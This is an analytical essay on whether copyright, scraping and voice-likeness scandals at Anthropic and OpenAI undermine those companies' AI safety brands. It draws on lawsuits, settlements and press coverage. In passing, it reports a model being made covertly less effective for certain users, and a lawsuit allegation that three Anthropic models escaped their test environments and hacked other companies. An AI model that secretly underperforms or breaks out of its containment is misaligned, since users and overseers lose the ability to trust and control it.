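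The honesty argument is narrower. Outsiders cannot repeat most of a developer's internal safety tests, so they have to take many of its claims on trust. If the company lies about anything important, they have less reason to believe its test results. Thompson describes an example of this dependence. When Anthropic released Fable, it announced that the model would become less effective, without telling the user, when used to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an older model. Users would have struggled to detect the hidden limits themselves, but Anthropic had published the policy. The episode is therefore better evidence that outsiders need to trust the company than that the company lied.

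The honesty argument applies to a copyright scandal only if the developer deceived people. Hiding what it copied gives people a reason to doubt its safety tests, but copying books and openly defending the practice in court does not, even if the developer is wrong about the law. The argument also weakens as independent auditors gain access, because people then rely less on the company's word.

Critics often combine accusations of dishonesty with other complaints. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the criticism that Anthropic is untrustworthy because its leaders misled stakeholders and broke or quietly weakened safety commitments. The complaint about commitments is already about safety, but if the leaders misled stakeholders about something else, critics need to explain how that bears on safety.

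The oversight argument is that some misconduct makes it harder to find out about a danger or to stop it, regardless of anyone's character or honesty. A non-disparagement agreement can silence an engineer who saw colleagues skip a safety test, even if a lawyer copied the wording from a bank's standard contract. This is the strongest of the four arguments where it applies, because the critic can point to a cause rather than infer a motive. But it doesn't obviously apply to an imitated voice or a pirated book. Even for exit agreements, the critic has to show that they deterred people from speaking about risks, and that other routes, such as reporting to a regulator, were not enough.

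Under the scope argument, safety should include harm to people's livelihoods and rights. An author who loses income to a chatbot, or an actress who loses control of her voice, would then have suffered an AI harm, and the developer responsible would be unsafe by definition. Companies encourage this reading when they promise to benefit humanity. People seem to hold those who make generous promises to a higher standard. In a study that Effron and colleagues cite, graduate students imagined a thesis adviser who either claimed to have their best interests at heart or openly put her own first. Whether she then helped them had a clear effect on their view of her integrity only if she had claimed to care.

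The strength of a commitment also matters. Research reviewed by Effron and colleagues found that a political leader who changed sides seemed more hypocritical if the original position had rested on moral rather than practical grounds. *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength* (Vaughan‐Johnston, 2023) found much the same for views whose holders were described as committed to them. A company founded to make AI safe fits that description well. These findings explain why breaking a safety promise would seem especially hypocritical, but they don't show that pirating books breaks such a promise.

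The scope argument is often a complaint that the developer promised too little. A novelist can believe the results of every safety test Anthropic has published and still think the company should have promised to respect authors. That is a reasonable criticism of how the industry defines safety, but it undermines the developer's safety brand only if the developer itself used "safety" in that wider sense.

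### Thompson's argument about belief

Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) reports that Anthropic's opponents think the company talks about principles while caring only about business, and uses safety as a cover for squeezing out competitors. In his June 2026 essay, Thompson, a technology business analyst, makes the less familiar argument that Anthropic means what it says, and that its sincerity lets it favour its own business.

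Thompson writes that people at Anthropic believe only they take the dangers of very powerful AI seriously enough, so a decision that strengthens the company seems to them to make the world safer. Anthropic said it had to keep users' data for 30 days to prevent people from getting round its guardrails, and Thompson can imagine the company later citing safety as a reason to train on that data. He also expects it to cite safety when it restricts other businesses' access to build on its models, while it sells more directly to users. He calls the fit between its policies and its profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". His closest comparison is Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right.

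Reece (2026) quotes an earlier piece in which Thompson interpreted one decision in both ways. As a business analyst, he saw a hard-nosed move to cut off potential competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters saw a regrettable step that kept responsible people in charge.

Thompson's argument fits the theory of undeserved benefits better, because a company that believes its own claims is not sending a false signal in the ordinary sense. Anthropic would resemble the opioid executive who slept well after his donation. Thompson does not apply the argument to pirated books, but someone could. Leaders who think humanity will be safer if they stay ahead might regard violating authors' rights as a minor harm by comparison. The safety mission would then have helped to cause the misconduct. This goes beyond the usual charge that the safety brand is hollow, since it would make a sincere brand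 more worrying than a cynical one. But developers without a safety brand have faced copyright complaints too, so ordinary competition may be enough to explain the conduct.

There is also evidence against the claim that Anthropic's safety decisions always suit its business. Huxiu reports that the company's refusal to give way to the Pentagon cost it a $200 million contract, and that the Pentagon had threatened to list it as a supply chain risk. The contract was worth only about 2% of Huxiu's figure of $9 billion in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025, but the threatened listing could have cost much more. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls some of the company's conduct deeply disappointing but also credits it with good decisions made "at substantial cost".

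Thompson does identify a real difficulty, which is that believers can justify almost any profitable decision. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) lists as one defence of Anthropic that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. That may be true, but without some limit, every sale would count as safety work. The informative cases are those where safety and profit conflict, such as the Pentagon contract, where Anthropic accepted a loss.

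### Fixing the distance from safety in advance

Cases have to be sorted before the scope argument is applied, because the argument may tempt people to redraw the safety domain after a scandal. Sorting them only as inside or outside the domain leaves exit agreements and governance on the border. All four kinds of case can be ranked using three facts that don't depend on critics' reactions: whether a company without AI could commit the same wrong, whether the conduct restrains people who could expose or stop a danger, and whether the developer had publicly presented the matter as part of safety before the scandal.

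| Kind of case | Possible without AI? | Restrains people who could expose or stop a danger? | Presented as part of safety beforehand? | Predicted frequency of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice likeness | Yes | No | No | Lowest |
| Copyright | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Exit agreements | Yes | Yes, if they cover criticism about risks | Not directly | High |
| Governance | Yes, but with different stakes | Yes, if the board can block a release | Yes | Highest |

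The three facts do not separate voice likeness from copyright. Copyright is slightly closer to safety because the books go into making the model, whereas a voice is part of how a company presents the finished product. Copying also affects many people's livelihoods, which gives the scope argument more support. The difference is small, though, because a model trained on lawfully purchased copies of the same books would be just as dangerous. If critics converted more often over the voice than over the books, that alone would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

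The difference between those cases and the other two matters more. Exit agreements can affect what the public learns about risks, but developers don't normally advertise severance terms as a safety measure. Governance comes closest to a safety claim, and this judgment doesn't depend on hindsight because OpenAI had presented its structure as a precaution before the board crisis.

Evidence that critics used disputes over voices or books to challenge a company's safety claims would weaken the hypothesis, especially if they argued from the company's character or honesty, because those arguments don't change what counts as safety. A governance crisis that few critics connected with safety would also weaken it.

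People who already distrust OpenAI may be more likely than its admirers to see hypocrisy in any of the four kinds of case, so a fair comparison also has to account for a critic's general opinion of the company. Where possible, comparing what the same critic wrote about different scandals is better, because that opinion is less likely to explain the difference.

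## Did copyright and scraping cases become charges against Anthropic's safety brand?

The domain-match hypothesis predicts that few critics will use a copyright scandal to attack a developer's safety claims. Since 2023, authors, music publishers and Reddit have sued Anthropic over the text it collected to build Claude. In 2026 the company also faced a public backlash for cutting up and scanning millions of printed books. Several critics did use these disputes to attack Anthropic's safety brand, but the clearest attacks came from companies suing it.

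### The pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026). Their case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned events from the company's first two years. In June 2021, co-founder Benjamin Mann downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website that distributes pirated books). In July 2022, employees downloaded about two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror, after engineers compared the two collections to avoid downloading books Anthropic already had.

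Mann and his colleagues used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Because of this, music publishers later accused Anthropic of distributing pirated books as well as copying them.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from a later lawsuit, cites evidence from the case that Anthropic's own archive team called Library Genesis a "blatant violation of copyright". Mann has admitted in a court filing that he discussed the download with Amodei and that Amodei approved it. Critics who use the character argument against Anthropic can therefore cite this admission as evidence that the chief executive was involved.

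In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training AI on books could be fair use. Fair use is copying that American law allows without the owner's permission, for example when the copier turns the work into something substantially new. NDTV's *Anthropic Destroyed Millions Of Books To Train Its AI Models* reports that Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and destroying them, because the company had paid for the books and kept the digital files to itself. He did not extend this protection to the pirated downloads.

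The authors therefore lost on the broader question of whether an AI company may train on their books without asking, but they could still go to trial over how Anthropic had obtained the pirated copies. The remaining claim was ordinary piracy, so Alsup's ruling also moved the case further from AI.

### The settlement

The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025 and announced a settlement in September. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) compares this with the usual minimum award of $750 per work. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the whole list. Alsup thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading but might still lose at trial.

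The list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because a book had to meet several conditions, including having a standard identification number and being registered with the US Copyright Office in time by its owner. Authors on the list gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books, but not claims over what its models produce or anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

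JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that the approval process took a year and that Alsup retired before the case ended. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Only 350 had validly opted out, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement.

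The dispute continued after final approval. Two groups of lawyers appealed in August over fees, and an author whose objection the judge had rejected appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Some authors who had opted out sued separately. Anthropic replied that a three-year time limit bars their claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

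### What the authors were angry about

Many authors were angry about the settlement, but they directed much of their anger at publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns writers about scams and bad contracts, collected reactions in the days after approval. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split the payment equally. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list and stood to receive about $21 million. Authors objected that publishers had written none of the books. One complained that her first publisher would collect half the money for two of her books, even though it had cost her the payment on three others by failing to register them.

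The blog Writer Beware lists formal objections to how the court notified authors, which books qualified, how little each book would earn and how much the lawyers wanted. One commenter on the blog called Anthropic "the thieves" and asked why it had got off so easily. Another said that a relative, a scholar, was happy both to be paid and to have Claude draw on the books. None of the reactions the blog quotes mentions Anthropic's safety claims.

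This is what the domain-match hypothesis predicts, but it supports the hypothesis only weakly. People reading about a settlement want to know when and how much they will be paid, and they have little reason to bring up dangerous models when discussing claim forms. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) likewise describes a dispute over unauthorised use of authors' work, but the guild represents writers and would probably focus on their rights whatever it thought of Anthropic's safety research.

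The reactions also show no sign of an insurance effect. Neither the author who wanted a larger payment nor the commenter who called Anthropic a thief gave it credit for its safety work. Some people may have been more lenient without saying so, but the authors who wrote in judged the company by what it had done with their books.

### Reddit and the "white knight"

Reddit sued Anthropic on 4 June 2025 and attacked the company's image. According to Claims Journal (2025), Reddit said in its complaint that Anthropic "bills itself as the white knight of the AI industry" when it is "anything but", and called its emphasis on trust and honesty "empty marketing gimmicks". TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent* quotes another passage, in which Reddit said the case was about "the two faces of Anthropic".

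The underlying dispute was about scraping, the use of automated programs to copy material from websites. Reddit said Anthropic had trained Claude on its users' posts since at least December 2021, in breach of its user agreement. Google had licensed the same material for $60 million a year, and OpenAI for $70 million a year. O'Brien (2025), in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*, points out that Reddit did not allege copyright infringement. It sued under California law, with claims including breach of contract and unfair competition.

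Reddit's best evidence for its charge of dishonesty was a July 2024 statement by an Anthropic spokesperson that Reddit had been on the company's block list for web crawling since mid-May. Reddit said its logs showed Anthropic's programs visiting the site more than 100,000 times in the months that followed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

If Reddit is right, this case strongly supports the honesty argument. Reddit could check Anthropic's statement about its crawlers only because it had the server logs. Other outsiders could not check the statement, just as they cannot repeat most of Anthropic's safety tests.

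On the false-signalling theory, the statement also made Anthropic more vulnerable to a charge of hypocrisy than it was over the pirated books. Anthropic had promised to stay off Reddit, so Reddit could accuse it of breaking a promise about the conduct at issue in the lawsuit. Reddit did not need to stretch the meaning of "safety" from testing models carefully to respecting other websites' rules.

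The 100,000 visits are less conclusive evidence than they appear. Claims Journal describes them as attempts to access Reddit's data, so some may have failed. PPC Land says it is hard to tell genuine visits by Anthropic's crawler from visits by impostors using its name. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

### A fight over whether the case is about copyright

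Anthropic moved the case to federal court by arguing that copyright law preempts, or overrides, Reddit's claims. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the company argues that there is "no qualitative difference" between those claims and copyright claims, while a Reddit spokesperson says the case "isn't about copyright at all". FindLaw reports that Anthropic also accused Reddit of avoiding a copyright claim because it would be harder to prove.

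The companies' dispute over jurisdiction was also about what kind of wrong Reddit had alleged. Anthropic wanted the court to treat the case as one about copying, while Reddit wanted it treated as one about broken promises, which fits much better with Reddit's attack on Anthropic's claims to be trustworthy.

The Copyright Act overrides a state claim only if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already grants. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), federal judge Trina Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts are that kind of material, but found that each of Reddit's claims contained something beyond the rights copyright grants.

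Reddit's user agreement restricts how visitors may access the site, whereas copyright does not. Reddit also said that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and interfered with Reddit's obligations to protect users' privacy. Reddit based its unfair competition claim partly on Anthropic's public statement that it honours robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should avoid. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had ignored the file while saying this.

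In March 2026, Thompson sent the case back to San Francisco Superior Court, where Reddit had filed it. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her as listing "affirmative misrepresentations made by Anthropic" among the alleged violations. Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) stresses her finding that the user agreement binds Anthropic. But she made that finding to decide which court should hear the case, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

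Thompson's ruling helps Reddit keep the case about trust, but it gives only limited support to the attack on the safety brand. A court can test the specific statement about robots.txt against server logs, but no court can easily decide whether a company is a white knight. The public claims with a clear legal use in this case are therefore about web crawling, and Reddit would have the same legal argument against a developer that had never mentioned safety.

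Legal specialists paid little attention to Anthropic's "white knight" image. McCarthy (2025), in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, calls the suit a dispute over the use of content and thinks Anthropic has strong preemption arguments, a view Thompson later rejected. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, added comments about the weak contract claim and the motives behind the suit. He saw OpenAI as an interested party because it was paying Reddit for a licence and would want its rivals to bear the same cost. O'Brien notes that Sam Altman was also one of Reddit's biggest shareholders.

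Goldman accused Reddit, rather than Anthropic, of hypocrisy. He wrote that the company presented itself as the defender of its users, yet "even Reddit's values have a price tag", because it was happy to let others profit from users' posts for a fee. Reddit would reply that its licences protect users, for instance by requiring licensees to respect deletions. Even so, his objection shows how easily each side in a commercial dispute can accuse the other of hypocrisy.

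### The music publishers

Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in October 2023 over lyrics from 499 songs. When Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* revealed the torrenting, they tried to add it to their case. Anthropic persuaded the court not to allow this, arguing that the torrenting was unrelated to the original claims and that adding it would transform the lawsuit. The publishers responded with a second suit on 28 January 2026, which also named Amodei and Mann as defendants. They sought more than $3 billion, compared with about $75 million in the first suit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over ‘brazen’ copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs*.

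Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) turns a copyright case almost directly into a charge against Anthropic's safety brand. On the first page of their argument, the publishers write that Anthropic "misleadingly claims to be an AI 'safety and research' company". As evidence, they cite its record of torrenting, which they say shows that it built its business on piracy.

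A company could pirate books and also do serious research on dangerous models, so the two halves of this accusation don't conflict in the way the publishers imply. The piracy makes the safety claim misleading only if the reader assumes something like the character argument, which the publishers don't state explicitly. They also don't question any safety test or policy in that part of the complaint.

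The publishers had material for a better argument. They allege that Anthropic concealed the torrenting during the first lawsuit, when each side had to hand over relevant evidence, and that they learned of it only from another case. If a court agreed, critics could use the honesty argument, because Anthropic would have hidden misconduct from people entitled to know about it. But the publishers use the alleged concealment to explain why they sued again and do not connect it to the company's claims about safety.

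The plaintiffs also say in the complaint that AI companies should develop the technology "ethically and responsibly" and in a way that protects songwriters' livelihoods. This is the scope argument, and a reader can accept it without believing that Anthropic's safety research is fake.

A federal judge has since dismissed claims in the second suit that Anthropic and Amodei had copied lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

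Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed a separate suit on 28 August 2026 that went much further in attacking the brand. They say Anthropic has contradicted its image as the "ethical AI company" by putting competitive advantage before the law. Most of the evidence they give for this is unrelated to music. They say Anthropic abandoned a 2023 safety commitment to stop training a model if it could not guarantee proper safeguards. They quote a departing researcher who found it hard to let the company's values govern its actions. They also cite an incident in which three Anthropic models got out of their testing environments and hacked three other companies.

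These are complaints about safety, which the domain-match hypothesis predicts will damage a safety brand. The August complaint is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the January one, even though it contains more about safety. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music describe what they consider careless conduct by Anthropic with its models, then present the piracy as another example of carelessness. They don't ask readers to infer carelessness with models from the piracy.

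The publishers cite competition as a link between Anthropic's change to its safety commitment and its torrenting of books. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had explained the change by saying it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The publishers say Anthropic also torrented books because it needed training data quickly to catch up with larger rivals. They say Mann consulted both Kaplan and Amodei before he downloaded Library Genesis.

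This is the best version of the character argument in any of the lawsuits, because it rests on a shared cause and some of the same decision-makers, but it is still incomplete. Mann made the first download when Anthropic was a few months old, nearly five years before the change to the safety commitment. Anthropic's later decision to buy books rather than pirate them can also be read as evidence that its conduct improved, although the company may only have wanted to reduce its legal risk. The argument would be stronger with evidence that competition had led Anthropic to release a model it had found unsafe in its own tests.

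Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also question Anthropic's public denial that it trained its commercial Claude models on books from the two shadow libraries. The publishers say the denial depends on what counts as training. They allege that Anthropic trained at least one commercial model on text generated by another model that had been trained on pirated books. If so, the denial might be literally true but misleading. A critic could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic's safety statements also depend on narrow definitions, but would need to find an example.

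ChannelNews' *Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy* reports that Anthropic rejected the allegations in the August suit, saying that training AI is fair use and that this was the third lawsuit in which the same lawyers had recycled allegations already before the courts. The firm Oppenheim + Zebrak did represent the publishers in both the January and August suits, so the two attacks on Anthropic's image are better counted as one legal team's strategy than as two independent criticisms.

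### What a plaintiff gains by quoting the brand

One reason for a plaintiff to attack a defendant's reputation, whether or not it believes the attack, is to press for a settlement. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that Reddit would prefer an agreement out of court and saw the lawsuit as its last option for forcing Anthropic back to negotiations over a licence. A company that depends on its reputation for responsibility may pay more to end a case that threatens it, so attacking Anthropic's safety brand could help Reddit even if Reddit's executives had no opinion about AI risk.

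Anthropic's safety brand could also affect the size of the award. American law allows a wide range of damages in copyright cases, and the music publishers have asked for a jury. For the 20,517 songs that the January suit lists in connection with training, the minimum of $750 each comes to about $15 million, while the maximum for wilful infringement comes to about $3.1 billion. Jurors who think the defendant is a fraud may choose a figure nearer the top. The publishers can prove infringement without showing that Anthropic misled anyone about safety, so their remark about its "safety and research" label is probably meant mainly to persuade.

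Reporters also repeated the memorable phrase "white knight." TechSpot even describes it as Anthropic's own assertion, although the words it quotes are from Reddit's complaint. As such a phrase spreads, readers may come to believe that a company made a grander claim than it did, which makes any misconduct look more hypocritical.

These incentives make the complaints weaker evidence of sincere opinion, but they don't make the accusations false. Mann's admission that Amodei approved the download is as informative in a hostile lawsuit as anywhere else. The lawyers could have argued only that Anthropic is a rich company that refuses to pay, but they also contrasted its conduct with its image. They must have expected judges, jurors or reporters to find that contrast persuasive, which suggests that at least some people take safety branding as a broad promise of good behaviour.

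The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks Thompson's ruling could encourage other plaintiffs to bring claims like Reddit's in state courts. Those plaintiffs would have a legal reason to search developers' public statements for promises that the developers' conduct contradicts. Some of the resulting attacks on safety brands would be by-products of legal strategy.

### Reporters without a stake

Writers who are not suing Anthropic provide a better test of whether people connect these cases to its safety brand on their own. Among the reports on Reddit's suit, Gizmodo's comes closest to making that connection in the reporter's own voice. It says Anthropic has tried to present itself as the industry's "good guy", but that repeated legal trouble calls its "supposedly 'ethical'" business practices into question. Gizmodo treats several lawsuits together as evidence of the company's character, which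 is more reasonable than relying on one.

Even so, Gizmodo criticizes Anthropic's ethics more than its handling of dangerous models. It mentions safety as one part of the company's ethical image, then questions its business practices. A reader could accept the criticism and still trust Anthropic to test its models. The article would clearly be a charge against Anthropic's safety brand only if "safety" meant good conduct in general.

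Maginative's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Allegedly Scraping Its Data Without Permission* is more cautious. It calls Reddit's accusation "particularly pointed" because Anthropic has built much of its brand on being more responsible than rivals such as OpenAI. The article treats the safety brand as a reason the accusation is embarrassing, which fits a hypocrisy penalty, but it does not conclude that the brand is hollow.

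Claims Journal mentions in one sentence that Anthropic publicly presents itself as more focused on safety and responsibility than some competitors, and then reports Reddit's attack. O'Brien concentrates on users' data, licences and the unusual absence of a copyright claim. Both treat the suit mainly as a commercial dispute, so reporters who could quote the same complaint differed in how much they made of the safety brand.

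All of these reporters were responding to a complaint that had already linked the case to Anthropic's safety brand, so Gizmodo's judgement is less independent than it seems. Reporters who had seen only the server logs and the user agreement might never have thought of the brand.

### The destroyed books

The backlash over scanned books is useful here because a court had found the scanning lawful and nobody needed to attack Anthropic's image to win a case about it. Anthropic began the work in 2024 under the name Project Panama. It bought used books in bulk, and its contractors cut off the spines, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The book website Literary Hub reports that the company looked for a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

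Alsup had described the cutting and scanning in his June 2025 ruling, but filings unsealed in January 2026 revealed more about the project's scale and Anthropic's wish to keep it quiet. Nelson's *Panama should be associated with happy thoughts and shady hats* quotes an internal memo describing an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". More coverage followed in late July and August, shortly after the settlement won final approval. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) compared the story to something by Ray Bradbury, whose best-known novel is about burning books.

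Much of this criticism was about culture and secrecy. Literary Hub says Anthropic exploited a loophole that lets buyers do as they like with a book. Nelson thinks buying books was a good alternative to piracy and that destroying common ones is "no big deal", but objects to the secrecy and to the loss of rare books. Secrecy could support the honesty argument if Anthropic had lied about the project, but companies keep many lawful plans secret from competitors, and not announcing the project is different from deceiving people about it.

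A further entry appeared in July in the OECD's collection of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training Sparks Copyright and Cultural Heritage* (2026) mentions possible harm to intellectual property and cultural heritage. Including the case reflects the broad view of AI harm from which the scope argument starts, but the entry's summary contains no conclusion about Anthropic's safety claims. The AI-generated summary also wrongly says that the scanning led to the $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement was over pirated downloads, and Alsup had ruled in Anthropic's favour on the scanning.

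The one critic in this group who mentions the safety brand shares this confusion. *Project Panama and Respect for Culture* calls the scanning "especially disrespectful" from a company that claims to pioneer "AI safety, morality, and the public good", and says Anthropic acted without any regard for copyright law. Le360's *Project Panama* (2026) more accurately reports that Anthropic first downloaded pirated books and later turned to buying printed ones. A critic can still find the destruction disrespectful, but not on the ground that Anthropic ignored the law when it bought the books.

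The essay applies a hypocrisy penalty, judging the act more harshly because of what Anthropic claims to be. It relies on the scope argument and has some basis for doing so. It cites Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, in which the company makes moral claims that go well beyond preventing disasters. Destroying rare books can plausibly conflict with a promise to serve the public good, even though it does not make Claude more dangerous. As Anthropic builds more of its reputation on such promises, it can dismiss fewer scandals as unrelated to its brand.

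## Did the Scarlett Johansson voice dispute count against OpenAI's safety claims?

Some critics did count the dispute against OpenAI's safety claims, usually because they thought Altman had lied about the voice. The domain-match hypothesis predicts that very few people would do this over an imitated voice. But the dispute became public within days of the resignations of the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team, and some critics wrote about both at once.

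### How Sky came and went

OpenAI began looking for voices well before it approached Johansson. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The company chose five actors and recorded them in June and July. On 11 September, Altman asked Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, to become a sixth voice. She declined a week later. On 25 September, OpenAI added the five voices to ChatGPT, including one called Sky.

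Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024. Three days later, before the two had spoken, OpenAI used Sky to demonstrate GPT-4o, a model that could hold a fairly natural spoken conversation. Altman posted the word "her" on X that day. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice, and the company withdrew it on 19 May. In a statement the next day, she said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" and that even her closest friends could not tell the voice from hers. Altman replied that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble her and apologised for not communicating better.

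Later that week, The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* reported that OpenAI had hired another actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. Some of the evidence came from documents OpenAI supplied, but the reporters also spoke to casting directors and the actress's agent. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. In brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

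This makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from recordings of Johansson, but it does not show why the company chose the actress who voiced Sky. OpenAI said that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had made the choice and that Altman had not followed the casting closely. Murati said she had not known what Johansson sounded like. However, as NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) points out, no one established whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration.

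NPR also asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. But about a dozen actresses were at least as close, and the researchers' models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her. The resemblance listeners heard was real, but because several actresses share it, it is poor evidence that OpenAI was trying to imitate Johansson in particular.

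The legal question was just as unsettled. In 1988, an appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler against Ford, which had hired an impersonator for an advertisement because Midler refused to sing in it. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared the two cases and thought Johansson might have a strong claim. But OpenAI had recorded Sky before it asked Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that OpenAI would still have to explain Altman's post and his last-minute approach to her.

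### Consent, or fitness to build powerful AI

Much of the criticism was about consent. Johansson asked for transparency and for laws to protect people's likenesses, and she said nothing about dangerous AI in her statement. The historian Bret Devereaux wanted AI companies to face real legal consequences for taking people's art, writing and voices. A person can hold these views without an opinion about OpenAI's safety research.

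Warzel (2024), in *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, connects the question of consent to the company's ambitions. He argues that OpenAI considers artificial general intelligence too important to wait for anyone's permission, an outlook he compares to "manifest destiny". Both he and Thompson, who writes about Anthropic, describe a sincere belief in the mission that encourages bad conduct. Warzel objects that a small group is remaking society without asking everyone else, which would be objectionable even if every model were safe. Although he does not extend his argument to safety, someone could, because a company that overrides an actress's refusal for the sake of its mission might also override a warning about a model.

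The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to counting the dispute against OpenAI's safety claims in *The OpenAI board was right*. He first says that the affair is "really about consent" and then turns to honesty. He sees a pattern in the denials about Sky, Altman's failure to tell the Senate about an indirect financial interest in OpenAI, and the old board's complaint in November 2023 that Altman was not consistently candid. He hopes the new board will recognise that such conduct does not suit a nonprofit that promised to serve humanity.

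Marcus's essay never mentions a safety test or a dangerous model. His criticism of OpenAI over the voice dispute becomes a criticism of its safety claims only because OpenAI had defined its duty to humanity largely as building AI safely.

Mowshowitz's *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* collects posts from other critics who went further. Noah Giansiracusa thought that the voice and the exit agreements together were reason enough for Altman to step down, because such an influential organisation needed "a stronger moral compass at the helm". Mario Cannistra wrote that Altman preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission, was "doing the same thing with AGI", and would apologise after everyone was dead. Cannistra's post relies only on the character argument to get from a dispute over a voice to a prediction of catastrophe. It is one person's sarcastic post, and it gives no reason to think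 that Altman would treat a dangerous model as he treated an actress.

The honesty argument is stronger, but only if OpenAI lied. Marcus called the claim of coincidence an obvious lie in an essay published on the day of Johansson's statement, before The Washington Post's report. That report weakened his accusation. Altman's post suggests that he had noticed the resemblance by May 2024 and was happy to draw attention to it, but it does not show that anyone had planned the resemblance a year earlier.

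There is still a narrower case against OpenAI. The journalist Nitasha Tiku recalled telling an OpenAI executive in September 2023 that Sky sounded like Johansson and asking whether this was deliberate, and he said it was not. If her memory is right, OpenAI knew about the resemblance for eight months and kept the voice, even after Johansson had turned down the job. That would be careless, and perhaps less than candid, but it would be much less serious than the fraud that critics described on the first day, and it would give people less reason to doubt what OpenAI says about its safety tests.

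Not all critics who were sure that OpenAI had lied connected the lie to safety. Shakeel, a commentator in Mowshowitz's collection, allowed that the old board might have worried about Altman's honesty because of its effect on safety, but said that the reported behaviour should have got Altman fired "at any company". On that view, the behaviour would be just as serious at a company that did not market itself on safety.

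Mowshowitz's reaction is perhaps the best evidence here for the domain-match hypothesis. He writes about catastrophic risks from AI and believed that OpenAI had lied repeatedly, so he had both a motive and grounds to attack its safety claims. Instead he described voice imitation as a problem where "the damage is limited" and society can adjust as it goes, and left technologies with larger potential harms for another post. This fits the finding that strong supporters of climate policy added less blame for climate hypocrisy, though it is only one writer's reaction.

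None of these critics was more lenient toward OpenAI because of its safety work. Some people defended the company, but they argued that an actress may use her natural voice even if she sounds like somebody famous. That defence would apply equally to a company with no safety brand.

### OpenAI's own rule about famous voices

The dispute was partly about safety, because OpenAI had itself treated the imitation of famous people as a safety matter. On 29 March 2024, about six weeks before the demonstration, it published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, about Voice Engine, a model that could reproduce a person's speech from a 15-second sample. Under the heading "Building Voice Engine safely", the company wrote that any broad deployment of such technology should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Voice Engine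 also powered ChatGPT's voices, which by then had included Sky for six months.

OpenAI had presented voice likeness as partly a safety issue before the scandal, so the dispute is a less clean test of the hypothesis than it first appears. A critic could say that the company had broken its own safety standard, without inferring anything from Altman's character. Mowshowitz made this argument, and thought that Johansson should have been the first name on any list of protected voices.

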